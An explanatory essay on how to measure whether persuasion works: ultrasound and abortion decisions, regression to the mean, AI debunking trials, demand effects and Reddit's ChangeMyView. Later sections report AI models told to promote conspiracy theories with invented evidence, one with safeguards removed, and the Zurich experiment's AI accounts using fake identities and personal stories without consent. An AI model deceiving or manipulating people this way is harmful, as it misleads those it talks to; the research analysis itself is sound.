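Here "law" is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The coefficient b is the trend before the change, c is the jump, and d is any change in the slope. The estimated jump was 2.3 points, close to the simple difference between the years. But its standard error was 2.1 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of more than 6. Twenty-four monthly figures weren't enough to detect an effect of this size reliably.

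A straight line fitted to the whole two years rose by about 0.2 points a month. The midpoints of the two years are twelve months apart, so a steady rise at that pace would produce a difference of about 2.4 points even if the law had no effect. But a straight line fitted to a sudden jump of 2.5 points would also rise by nearly 0.2 points a month, so the data can't show whether the change was steady or sudden. Comparing states can provide the control group that a single clinic lacks. A comparison of 21 states that had ultrasound laws with 22 potential control states found no significant effect on abortion rates, though most such laws require less than Wisconsin's.

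### Did the law work through viewing?

Upadhyay and colleagues used mediation analysis to find out how the law might have worked. This method divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that doesn't. They estimated how much the law increased viewing and how strongly viewing was associated with continuing the pregnancy, then multiplied the two. The part that passed through viewing was about 2.6 percentage points. (The paper prints 0.26, but its confidence interval of 0.019 to 0.033 shows the figure should be 0.026.) The remaining part was close to zero, and they concluded that viewing fully explained the law's effect.

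There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. Women still had some choice about looking, especially in the first year, so the link between viewing and continuing has the same selection problem as in Los Angeles. The conclusion also implies a surprisingly strong effect. After the law, viewing rose by about 30 percentage points and continuation by 2.5, so if viewing explains the whole rise, about 8 of every 100 additional viewers continued their pregnancies because they looked. This could be true if the image most affected women who would have avoided it before the law. A simpler explanation is that money, the spoken description or an existing trend may have produced part of the rise.

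The results by certainty also differed from those in Los Angeles. Among Milwaukee women who told staff their decision was firm, the share continuing their pregnancies rose from 7.1 to 9.6 percent. Among those who were uncertain or had no recorded answer, it rose only from 43 to 44 percent.

### What women said in interviews

One possible reason for this difference is that women don't always tell clinic staff about their doubts. Upadhyay and colleagues interviewed 23 of the clinic's patients in 2015, of whom 19 had looked at the image. Most said it had no effect on their decision, and several said it made them surer about having the abortion. Two said looking had helped them decide to continue the pregnancy. Both had been unsure beforehand but had told staff they were certain.

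Their accounts also show how hard it is to separate the effect of the image from that of everything else in a woman's life. One was ten weeks pregnant. Her boyfriend wanted her to have the abortion, while her mother disapproved and had offered to adopt the baby. She said looking at the scans may have changed her mind, but also that she had already been having those thoughts. The other woman's account is the clearest case of an image apparently affecting a decision. She had five children and had gone back and forth for weeks. At 16 weeks pregnant, she watched the fetus kick and move its hand across its face, and she described this as the moment she knew how she felt.

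Earlier interviews had also produced mixed results. For *Women's perspectives on ultrasound viewing in the abortion care context* (2012), Kimport and colleagues interviewed 20 women in two states in the American heartland. Some accounts supported abortion opponents' claim that viewing can dissuade women, and some supported abortion-rights advocates' claim that it can cause distress. Other women said that viewing had helped them cope with the abortion. In *What it does and does not do*, an interview study of 15 women in South Africa, most found viewing painful but didn't change their minds, while three then decided to continue their pregnancies. These interviews make it credible that the image sways some women, but they included too few participants to show how many.

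### What randomized trials have tested

No randomized trial appears to have assigned women to see or not see an ultrasound before deciding about an abortion. Forcing a patient to look, or refusing to let her, would be hard to justify. Researchers could instead randomly choose which patients staff invite to look, and let each woman decide whether to do so. ANSIRH reports that women are more likely to view the ultrasound when a clinic's policy is to offer it, so more women in the invited group would look. Comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited, whether or not they looked (an intention-to-treat analysis), would avoid the selection problem.

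The existing trials test the mechanism proposed in the 1983 editorial, that seeing the fetus strengthens attachment to it. They can't show how a scan affects an abortion decision, because the women in them were continuing their pregnancies.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Fetal Images Produced in Virtual Reality on Maternal-Fetal Attachment*, randomly divided pregnant women at a South Korean hospital into two groups and analysed the results of 80. All of them saw a 3D ultrasound, and half also used a headset to see their own fetus in virtual reality. About six weeks later, the total attachment score had risen for 70 percent of the virtual reality group and 65 percent of the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Without the control group, the 70 percent figure would have looked like a success for virtual reality. Attachment normally grows as a pregnancy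 advances, so most women's scores would be expected to rise anyway.

The trial did find a difference on one of the scale's five parts, the one that measures interaction with the fetus. Scores on that part rose for 43 percent of the virtual reality group and 13 percent of the other group. These percentages make the difference look clearer than it is, because the virtual reality group started slightly lower and both groups finished with the same average, 3.8 out of 5.

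A larger trial, reported by Westerneng, de Jonge and colleagues (2021) in *The effect of offering a third‐trimester routine ultrasound on pregnancy‐specific anxiety*, tested the offer of an extra scan late in pregnancy. It used data on 1,275 women from 60 Dutch midwifery practices, some of which offered the scan. On a bonding scale from 19 to 95, the offer made a difference of 0.37 points (confidence interval −0.18 to 0.92). About half the control group had a scan during the same period for other reasons, which would have diluted any effect, but excluding those women hardly changed the estimate. All the women would also have been offered earlier scans, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of seeing a fetus for the first time. Westerneng and colleagues note that earlier claims of a benefit for bonding came from interviews and studies without a control group, while the few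 trials had found no effect.

Coté, Dilsaver and colleagues (2025), in *Prenatal attachment interventions*, pooled research on many ways to strengthen prenatal attachment. For ultrasound, they estimated an increase of 0.20 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.50, so the effect could be moderate or absent. They included before-and-after studies with no control group, arguing that cheaper designs are useful when an intervention carries little risk. They found the evidence for attachment interventions in general more compelling after adding non-randomized studies. Some of that added strength may come from the ordinary growth of attachment during pregnancy.

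Trials with smokers measured behaviour instead of feelings. Stotts and colleagues (2009), in *Ultrasound feedback and motivational interviewing targeting smoking cessation*, randomly assigned 360 pregnant smokers to standard advice, the same advice plus an ultrasound session about the effects of smoking on the fetus, or the ultrasound session plus more intensive counselling. At the end of pregnancy, tests for a by-product of nicotine confirmed that 10.8, 14.2 and 18.3 percent respectively had stopped smoking, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The ultrasound seemed to help light smokers, of whom 25.8 percent stopped with advice and ultrasound, against 15.6 percent with advice alone. *Specification of Change Mechanisms in Pregnant Smokers for Malleable Target Identification* reports that among heavy smokers, 2.3 percent stopped with ultrasound and 7 percent without it.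 One suggested explanation is that seeing an apparently healthy fetus reassured them. These subgroup results are tentative, but they show that the same image could have opposite effects on different people. In an older trial of 129 women, more gave up smoking and alcohol if they could see the screen and hear a detailed explanation.

### Why 78 percent and 0.6 points are so far apart

The 78 percent from pregnancy centres can't be compared directly with the 0.6 points from Los Angeles, because the first is a share of one group and the second is a difference between two groups. The closest Los Angeles equivalent to the 78 percent is the 1.6 percent of viewers who continued their pregnancies.

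As Care Net argued, much of the gap between 78 percent and 1.6 percent arises because the two groups of women were different. Giebel writes that some centres report that only around 30 percent of their clients are planning or seriously considering abortion, whereas all the women in the Los Angeles sample had come to an abortion provider.

The effect may also differ between abortion clinics and pregnancy centres. In Los Angeles, the gap between viewers and non-viewers was about 0.2 points among highly certain women and 3.5 among less certain ones. If undecided women are easier to sway, viewing could matter more at pregnancy centres, and the 0.6-point figure doesn't exclude that possibility. But if viewing added 3.5 points at the centres too, 74 or 75 of every 78 women counted as choosing life after a scan would have done so without seeing it.

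## How much would opinions move with no persuasion at all?

Many people who rate the same statement twice give two different numbers, even when nothing has happened in between. Across a whole population, most of these changes cancel out. They don't cancel out when researchers select people by their first answer, as persuasion studies often do to exclude those who already agree. The selected group's average then tends to move back toward the population average, and it moves more when answers to the question are noisier or the group's first answers were further from that average.

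### Why a second rating lands closer to the average

Suppose each rating has two parts. One is a stable view, T. The other is noise, e, which covers passing moods, a hasty reading of the question and wherever the slider happened to stop. The two ratings are

X₁ = T + e₁ and X₂ = T + e₂.

The noise averages zero, is unrelated to T, and on one occasion has nothing to do with the noise on the other. Nobody's stable view changes, so this is a model of a world without persuasion. The two ratings have only T in common. The correlation between them, known as the test-retest correlation, is therefore the share of all the variation in ratings that comes from stable differences between people:

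r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e)).

Let μ be the population's average rating. A person who gives a rating far above μ probably has a high stable view, but probably also had some upward noise that day. On average, a fraction r of the distance from μ belongs to the stable view and the rest is noise. (This is exact if both parts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and often a fair approximation if they don't.) The noise in the second rating averages zero, so a person who first answered x has an expected second rating of

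E(X₂ | X₁ = x) = μ + r(x − μ).

The expected fall is the first rating minus this:

x − μ − r(x − μ) = (1 − r)(x − μ).

For a group, use of the formula is the same, with the average first rating in place of x. This fall is called regression to the mean. Nobody drifts if r is 1, because the question has no noise, while a group falls all the way to the population average if r is 0, because the first ratings were pure noise. The same formula makes people recruited for low ratings rise, so a study of people who oppose a policy could find growing support for the policy even if nobody was persuaded.

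### A study that persuades nobody

Take a belief rated from 0 to 100, with a population mean of 40, a standard deviation of 25 and a test-retest correlation of 0.8. Researchers recruit only people who answer above 50, which is about a third of the population. Treating the ratings as normally distributed, these recruits average 66.7 on the first rating, or 26.7 points above the mean. With no persuasion, they should fall by

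(1 − 0.8) × 26.7 = 5.3 points.

About 27 percent of the recruits would end at or below 50, and a before-and-after count would treat all of those people as converted. About 64 percent would give a lower rating than before. The result looks even more impressive in standard deviations. Because the cutoff removed all the low ratings, the recruits' first ratings have a standard deviation of only 13.4 points, so the fall of 5.3 points is 0.4 standard deviations.

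This many people cross the line because some of them held a stable view below it all along. With these figures, the noise has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a person whose stable view is 45 will answer above 50 about a third of the time. When such people get into the study, their second rating will usually be lower. People with a stable view of 55 will answer below 50 just as often, but the study then excludes them, so it doesn't record their ratings going back up.

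### Noisy questions and extreme cutoffs

The table shows how the drift changes with the quality of the question and the strictness of the cutoff. The mean and standard deviation are the same as before.

| Test-retest correlation | Who is recruited | Average first rating | Fall with no persuasion | Share back at or below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Above 50 | 67 | 2.7 points | 19% |
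| 0.8 | Above 50 | 67 | 5.3 points | 27% |
| 0.6 | Above 50 | 67 | 10.7 points | 39% |
| 0.8 | Above 75 | 86 | 9.3 points | 46% |

Single questions are often noisy. After their 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs, Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran a public website, DebunkBot, where anyone could argue with an AI about a conspiracy theory. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) found that ratings on the site's single slider bunched at 0, 50 and 100. The slider starts at 50, so visitors who click through without touching it look the same as visitors who are uncertain. The most common pair of answers, given by 9 percent of respondents, was 100 before and 100 after. Anyone who starts at 100 can only stay there or go down, which is another reason ratings can drift downwards.

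The website had no control group. Dollman found that 61 percent of respondents became less certain of their theory, 17 percent became more certain, and the rest didn't change. The 61 percent alone is not evidence of persuasion, since 64 percent of the recruits in the invented study would also give a lower rating. The 17 percent is more informative, because noise alone would normally make more people than that more certain. But most visitors left before finishing, and about a third of those who finished kept their answers out of the data, so even this comparison is only suggestive.

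If researchers recruit people across the whole scale, the group's average distance from the mean is zero, and so is its expected drift. But if they then report how many of the people who started on one side crossed over, they have selected people by their first rating, and that count can still include drift.

Averaging several questions helps too, because their noise partly cancels out. In the invented study, averaging four equally good questions with unrelated noise would cut the drift from 5.3 points to about 1.5. So would averaging four baseline ratings taken on different days. Researchers can also screen people with one rating and then measure change from a new one, so that most of the regression happens before the study starts.

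The time between ratings also matters. People who rate a statement twice within a quarter of an hour may remember their first number and repeat it, including any noise in it, which keeps r high. Over months, people forget that number, and some stable views really do change. Those Nerdy Girls' *How stable are conspiracy theory beliefs?*, an overview from a science communication site, describes several studies that found strong correlations between conspiracy beliefs measured weeks or months apart. In another study it covers, which questioned 498 people in Australia and New Zealand seven times over six months, most people's beliefs stayed stable, but some changed. Regression can occur even when the correlation is "strong", since a correlation of 0.8 produced the 27 percent of false conversions above.

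### What the control groups did in the 2024 conspiracy study

The 2024 study in which believers in conspiracy theories argued with GPT-4 Turbo selected participants in a way that invites this problem. Costello and colleagues had the AI condense each person's description of a theory they found convincing into a single statement. They kept only people who had described a real conspiracy theory and rated the statement at or above the midpoint of the belief scale. They then randomly assigned 60 percent of them to argue with the AI, for 8.4 minutes on average, and the rest to the neutral chat.

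The study became known for reducing conspiracy beliefs by about 20 percent, which is close to the before-and-after change among people who argued with the AI. Drift made up only about 5 percent of that change in the first experiment. In the second, belief fell by 19.4 percent of its starting level among people who argued with the AI and by 2.9 percent in the control group, so drift made up about 15 percent. Most of the reported reduction therefore remains after subtracting drift. The effect was 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 points (confidence interval 10.1 to 14.7) in the second.

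The first experiment's conversion rate of 27.4 percent is almost the same as the 27 percent in the invented study, where nobody was persuaded. We can tell that the AI caused most of the conversions in the real experiment only because the control group's rate was 2.4 percent.

The control groups likely drifted so little for two reasons. Only minutes passed between the two ratings, and the cutoff hardly affected who took part. In the first experiment, it excluded 3.5 percent of those who gave a first rating, while 72.2 percent stayed in. The participants had already chosen theories they found convincing, so the relevant average is how strongly people believe a theory they have just named as their own. That is far higher than the public's belief in any particular theory, so the participants' distance from the average, x − μ, was small. Researchers who gave everyone the same statement and kept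 only the few who strongly agreed should expect more drift.

Drift can also hide part of an effect. In the first experiment, participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the chat. The experiment had not selected them for high belief in these theories. Average belief fell by 3.1 points among people who had argued with the AI and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. The difference is about 4.7 points, so a before-and-after comparison of the AI group alone would have missed about a third of the effect.

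### Science's expression of concern

In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to possible problems while a journal looks into them. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had learned that others had trouble reproducing some of the published numbers from the public data. They found that the analysis code had not applied the screening criteria as the paper described, and that an error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. They sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

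Screening mistakes can matter a great deal for a before-and-after count, because the rule for who gets in determines how far the group will drift. They matter less when comparing randomly assigned groups, provided the screening uses only answers given before assignment. A looser or stricter cutoff then changes the drift in both groups by about the same amount, so subtracting one group's change from the other's removes it. The cutoff may still change the effect itself, if the extra people are easier or harder to persuade than the others. Extraneous rows in the data are a different problem, and only a reanalysis can show how much they mattered.

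Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), the study's public data archive, has included the final corrected data since the end of September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the reduction reported in the summary is still about 20 percent. The 16.8- and 12.3-point figures come from the original analysis, so the corrected values may differ slightly.

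Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist outside the team, also said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The article doesn't give the size of the effects, but errors in the original dataset can't affect new experiments, as they could a reanalysis.

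### New trials with the same kind of control group

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two new experiments by the original researchers, with 2,193 people in total. The second included a control group to rule out regression to the mean. The researchers randomly assigned each person in that group to talk with an AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better companions, so that the result wouldn't depend on the peculiarities of a single topic.

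Belief fell by 1.4 points in the control group and by 14.6 points among people who argued with the AI. After adjustment for first ratings, the difference was 13.1 points. Among people who started above the midpoint, 23.1 percent of those who argued with the AI ended below it, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group. People dropped out of the argument more often than the neutral chat (5.1 against 2.4 percent), but the effect was still 12.5 points when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

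They also checked whether their way of measuring belief could have produced the change. In the standard procedure, people write out their evidence just before giving their first rating. This might temporarily raise their confidence or make them notice gaps in their case, and either would distort the starting point. In the first experiment, belief fell by 10.9 points under the standard procedure and by 10.3 when people gave the first rating before writing out their evidence. Another group rated a statement that left out their specific evidence, to test whether people were only conceding that one argument had been wrong, and their belief fell by 13.3 points. The effect persisted under both changes, though the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points or more.

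That first experiment had no neutral chat, but its groups can still be compared, since drift should affect them all alike. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Some of that may be drift too. If these people would have drifted by the same 1.4 points as the later control group, this kind of persuasion lowered belief by about 2.4 points. The gap of about 7 points between this group and the standard one doesn't depend on an estimate of drift, and it suggests that evidence and argument caused most of the standard group's drop in belief.

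The effects were smaller for new conspiracy theories, about which less evidence was available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one run within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the other within days of the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, arguing with the AI lowered belief by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second, or 0.38 and 0.37 standard deviations. The invented study had a fall of 0.4 standard deviations with no persuasion, so real effects of this size are easy to confuse with drift if there is no control group.

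In both experiments, a third group read a fixed list of the known facts. The AI lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list did, so the list lowered it by only about a point. Other trials compare the AI with a plain statement that the belief is wrong. ADL, an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, describes one such trial with 1,224 people who endorsed antisemitic conspiracy theories. One group argued with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another talked with it about working from home, and a third was only told that the belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. Including a group like the last one helps separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of learning that somebody disapproves of the belief.

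### Do the strongest believers change most?

Regression to the mean can also distort claims about who is easiest to persuade. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested AI conversations on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The conversations reduced belief more than a control chat did. The researchers call it promising that the people with the strongest initial beliefs changed most.

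People with the highest first ratings should fall furthest even if nobody talks to them. In the invented study, a person who starts at 60 is expected to fall 4 points, and one who starts at 90 is expected to fall 10. To learn whether AI is better at persuading strong believers, researchers have to compare them with control group members who started equally high. Studies that do so have given mixed results. *Just the Facts* found no detectable difference in the AI's effect between strong and weak believers. The AI was somewhat more effective with stronger believers after Kirk's assassination, but not after the attempt on Trump's life.

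### People who start out uncertain

Another way to limit regression is to recruit people from the middle of the scale. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They also wanted to compare persuasion towards and away from a false belief in the same kind of person, because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in too many other ways. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. The AI was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Another AI system fact-checked the theories and rated 91 percent of them false.

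The participants sent four or five messages on average. In most of the experiments, the AI had permission to invent evidence.

| AI system | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
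| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

These are all before-and-after changes, and no group had a neutral chat. The researchers left out such a control group because those in earlier experiments had barely changed. The design still provides good evidence of persuasion, because the researchers randomly assigned which side the AI took. Any drift should push both groups in the same direction, so it can't explain why belief rose in one and fell in the other.

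GPT-5.2 was the exception among the systems tested. When told to promote a theory, it tried to do so in only 21 percent of conversations and usually argued against it, so belief fell by 14.0 points. GPT-4o also failed to argue for the theory in 15 percent of conversations when told to use only accurate arguments. But when it did argue for the theory under that instruction, it could still raise belief by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

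The two directions differed in ways the averages don't show. With the safeguards removed, 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. In the researchers' example of the procedure, one participant's belief that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, about four times the average rise for standard GPT-4o. A second chat then corrected the AI's false claims, and the rating dropped to 10. On average, these corrections also left people believing their theory less than they had at the start. In a final experiment, people drafted social media posts about their theory. Arguments against the theory had a large effect on what they were willing to post, while arguments for it had little effect.

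The rise of 13.6 points in the table's first row equals 1.19 standard deviations of the first ratings, because the cutoffs limited those ratings to a narrow range. Measured against the invented population's standard deviation of 25 points, the same rise would be 0.54 standard deviations.

The missing control group matters most for the claim that AI is about equally good at promoting and debunking conspiracy theories. Call the true upward effect F, the true downward effect G, and the drift d. Belief changes by F + d in one group and by −G + d in the other. Subtracting the second change from the first gives F + G, with no drift in it. For GPT-4o without safeguards, that total is 25.7 points. But comparing the size of the two effects requires F − G, which is the sum of the two changes minus twice the drift:

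F − G = 13.6 − 12.1 − 2d = 1.5 − 2d.

With no drift, the difference is 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. If these participants would have drifted down by 1.4 points, like the control group in *Just the Facts*, the difference would be 4.3 points, and the AI would have been clearly better at promoting the theories than at debunking them. The true drift was probably smaller, because these participants started at 55 on average and had not been chosen for strong belief. But the earlier control groups were committed believers, so we can't use them to estimate how much uncertain people drift. Including a third group that had a neutral chat would have measured the drift directly.

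## Can people, or those who persuade them, say whether a mind was changed?

A control group removes drift from a count, but it can't fix a poor measure of what changed. Nobody can observe a belief directly, so researchers and campaigners rely on what people say about their own views, or on what a persuader says about them. People may misremember what they used to think, or give the answer they believe the questioner wants. Whoever reports the result can also choose which answers count as a success, as pregnancy centres do when they count the intention a woman last stated.

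### Remembering an earlier view

The simplest method is to ask people afterwards whether they changed their minds. They then have to compare their present view with a remembered one, and someone who has just come round to a policy may remember having been less opposed than they really were. As before, let B be the view before the conversation and A the view after it. Suppose that the memory of B slides a fraction k of the way towards A. The person then remembers having started at

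B + k(A − B)

and reports a change of (1 − k)(A − B). If k is a half, someone who moved from 20 to 60 remembers starting at 40, and reports a change of 20 points instead of 40. If k is 1, they sincerely say that they have always thought so. Memory can also err in the other direction, since the story of how a chatbot changed your mind is better if you started out firmly opposed. Asking more people doesn't remove either error. Nor does a control group, because if everyone's memory slides by the same fraction, the difference between the groups shrinks by that fraction too.

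Most AI persuasion experiments avoid the problem by asking for a rating before the conversation as well as after it. But people may then repeat their first answer to seem consistent, or work out what the study is about. The political scientists Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that researchers could largely dismiss such concerns, and recommended asking before and after whenever possible. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that this conclusion rests on only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers. Researchers who distrust the first rating can leave it out and compare only the final ratings of randomly assigned groups, but they then need more participants to detect the same effect.

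People also can't reliably say how someone persuaded them. In a fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told an AI to use a single strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Yet the people it talked to rated it above professional canvassers on all seven strategies in the questionnaire, and the biggest gap was for a different strategy, getting people to plan how they would act. The researchers suggest that the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

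### Giving the answer that seems wanted

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Random assignment doesn't remove it from a persuasion study. A person who has just spent ten minutes hearing arguments for a policy knows which answer would count as success, while a person who has chatted about something neutral doesn't. If D is the extra movement from people answering to please, the average change is

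effect + drift + D

in the persuasion group and only drift in the control group. Subtracting one from the other leaves the effect plus D.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tried to find out how large D usually is. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people, and randomly chose some participants to learn the hypothesis beforehand. One of the experiments, for example, tests whether people prefer a news story when it comes from an outlet friendly to their party. The quantity of interest was a difference between two differences:

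(treatment − control, among people told the hypothesis) − (treatment − control, among people not told).

The experiment's effect was not larger among participants who knew what the researchers expected, as we would expect if participants were trying to help. In some versions, the researchers told one group that they expected a rise and another that they expected a fall, and the results still didn't follow the stated expectation.

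Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about using force against a country developing nuclear weapons, and by about 5 points in one about welfare. Among participants from a commercial survey company, it made no detectable difference. So some people can produce a demand effect, but they seem to do it only when paid.

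Some participants guess the hypothesis without being told. Mummolo and Peterson identified those who had correctly guessed the purpose of one experiment and looked at their behavior in the next. The effect was 6 points larger among them than among the others, though chance could explain the gap. These participants made up about 38 percent of the sample, so if the gap was real and came entirely from wanting to please the researchers, they would have inflated the overall effect by 2 to 3 points. When Mummolo and Peterson subtracted 3 points from each of 40 effects found in earlier survey experiments, only two lost statistical significance.

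Other research mostly agrees that demand effects are small, though not always zero:

- De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately signalled to participants which answers they were hoping for in 11 standard tasks. The resulting bounds on the demand effect averaged 0.13 standard deviations.
- *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 results from 52 studies that gave participants such cues. The cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with wide variation.
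- *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* used Prolific, the recruitment site that supplied participants to Hackenburg and colleagues. Telling people the hypothesis changed what they thought the study was about but not how they answered, even in an experiment meant to change attitudes towards a group.
- A review of the evidence by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that their potential impact is limited and that good design normally deals with them.

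This matters more when the effect under study is small. A bias of 3 points would account for about a fifth of the 13.9-point average effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found for AI. It would account for most of a shift of about four points, the larger of the two in the experiment with Harris and Trump supporters.

The small demand effects may also be due to inattention. In the experiments by Mummolo and Peterson, many people couldn't pick the hypothesis out of a list a few minutes after reading it. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) describes an argument by another researcher, Sood, that participants show no demand effects simply because they aren't attentive enough to have any. Someone who has exchanged messages with a chatbot for fifteen minutes is paying attention and almost certainly knows which side it is on, so demand effects could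 be larger in persuasion chats than in ordinary surveys. They could also work in the opposite direction, since people who resent being pushed may report less change than they feel.

Comparing two persuaders is safer than comparing one with a neutral chat. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI and human persuaders argued for the same positions, and participants weren't told which kind they had. Any wish to please should have been about equally strong in both groups, so most of it cancels out of the AI's lead. The researchers also point out that part of the AI's effect was still detectable months later, which is hard to explain if people were only saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This argument doesn't apply to the larger part of the effect, which faded. That part may have been sincere persuasion that wore off, or it may have included some politeness.

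### What a delta records

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who reconsider or modify their opinion because of a reply award it a "delta", after the mathematical symbol for change. The forum has attracted researchers and AI developers, including OpenAI, which based a persuasion test on it.

Deltas are useful as a measure because the poster writes down the opinion before anyone argues with it, so nobody has to rely on memory, and then decides whether it has changed. But a poster can award a delta without giving up the original opinion. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary by University of Zurich researchers of their own experiment on the forum, reproduces a discussion that began with a proposal to pay teachers more if their subjects are in high demand. The poster gave one delta to a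 commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored, and another to a commenter who argued for raising all teachers' pay. The poster did not say in either reply that they had abandoned the original proposal.

Deltas also record movement in only one direction. A comment that irritates the poster into holding the opinion more firmly scores zero, the same as a comment nobody read, so a tally of deltas can't show that a comment backfired. And the posters asked to hear the other side, in a forum where conceding a good point is polite.

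### The University of Zurich's covert experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich researchers used AI-powered accounts to comment on 1,061 posts without telling anyone. They first filtered out posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three arms. In the generic arm, the AI saw only the post. In the personalized arm, it also received another AI's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's earlier comments. In the community-aligned arm, the comments came from a model trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

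For each post, the system wrote 16 draft replies and an AI judge picked a winner in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and the account posted it after an average delay of about 15 minutes. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that the accounts used fake identities and personal stories to support their arguments, so users may have awarded some deltas for invented experiences.

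| Who commented | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18.0% | 13 to 25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12 to 23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5 to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2 to 3% |

Posts were randomly assigned to arms, so the three AI rates can be compared with one another. They are weak evidence that personalization helped. If the arms were about equal in size, the 1.2-point difference between the personalized and generic versions has a confidence interval from about −7 to 10 points. The community-aligned model did worse than the generic version, although it was trained on successful comments. This may be partly because it was based on one AI model, while the other two arms drew on three.

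The human rate is harder to compare with the AI's, because people chose which posts to answer instead of being assigned them at random. Many people write only a hurried sentence, whereas each AI comment was selected from 16 candidates before it was posted. On the other hand, people can pick the arguments they expect to win, while the AI had to answer whatever passed the filter. To account for some of these differences, the researchers counted only human comments that replied directly to the poster, which the forum's rules require to challenge the opinion, and they report that the results held after adjusting for how quickly a comment appeared. They also compared the AI with experienced users who had at least 30 deltas. The generic version had a higher success rate than 96 percent of these users, and the personalized version than 98 percent. Casual commenters are therefore unlikely to explain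 the whole gap, but the experienced users still chose which posts to answer.

The researchers also discarded every post that was deleted after they had commented on it, which reduced 1,061 posts to 478. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posts would make any commenter look more persuasive. It is unclear from the summary whether the human rate also excludes deleted posts.

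Even a perfect match between human and AI comments would leave out the counterfactual for the poster. A post attracts many comments, so a low success rate for each comment is compatible with a high rate of changed minds. Suppose a post receives 20 direct replies from people, each with an independent 2.7 percent chance of a delta. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.973²⁰ = 0.42.

In this invented case, 42 percent of posters would award a delta with no AI involved. Some of the posters who gave one to an AI would have given it to a person who made the same point an hour later. To measure what the AI added, the researchers could have kept the AI out of a random share of eligible posts and compared the percentage of posters in each group who awarded a delta to anyone.

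The size of the result also depends on what is counted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for the AI accounts and puts their comments at 1,783. That is about 8 deltas per 100 comments, less than half the 18 percent in the headlines. Both rates describe the same deltas on the same forum, but the lower one includes follow-up replies and posts that later disappeared, so it isn't comparable with the 2.7 percent for humans.

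### The dispute over consent

Secrecy had a scientific purpose. *Can AI Change Your View?* argues that earlier studies relied on paid participants who knew researchers were watching them. Posters who don't know they are in an experiment can't adjust their answers to please the experimenter, though this also means they can't consent to taking part.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had run, and the moderators informed the members in April 2025. According to Ho (2025), Reddit called it an "improper and highly unethical experiment". The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators answered that researchers had already studied the risks of manipulation by AI extensively, and did not need to experiment on people without their consent.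 Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes both sides on his blog, along with the university's position that the project yielded important insights and its risks were minimal.

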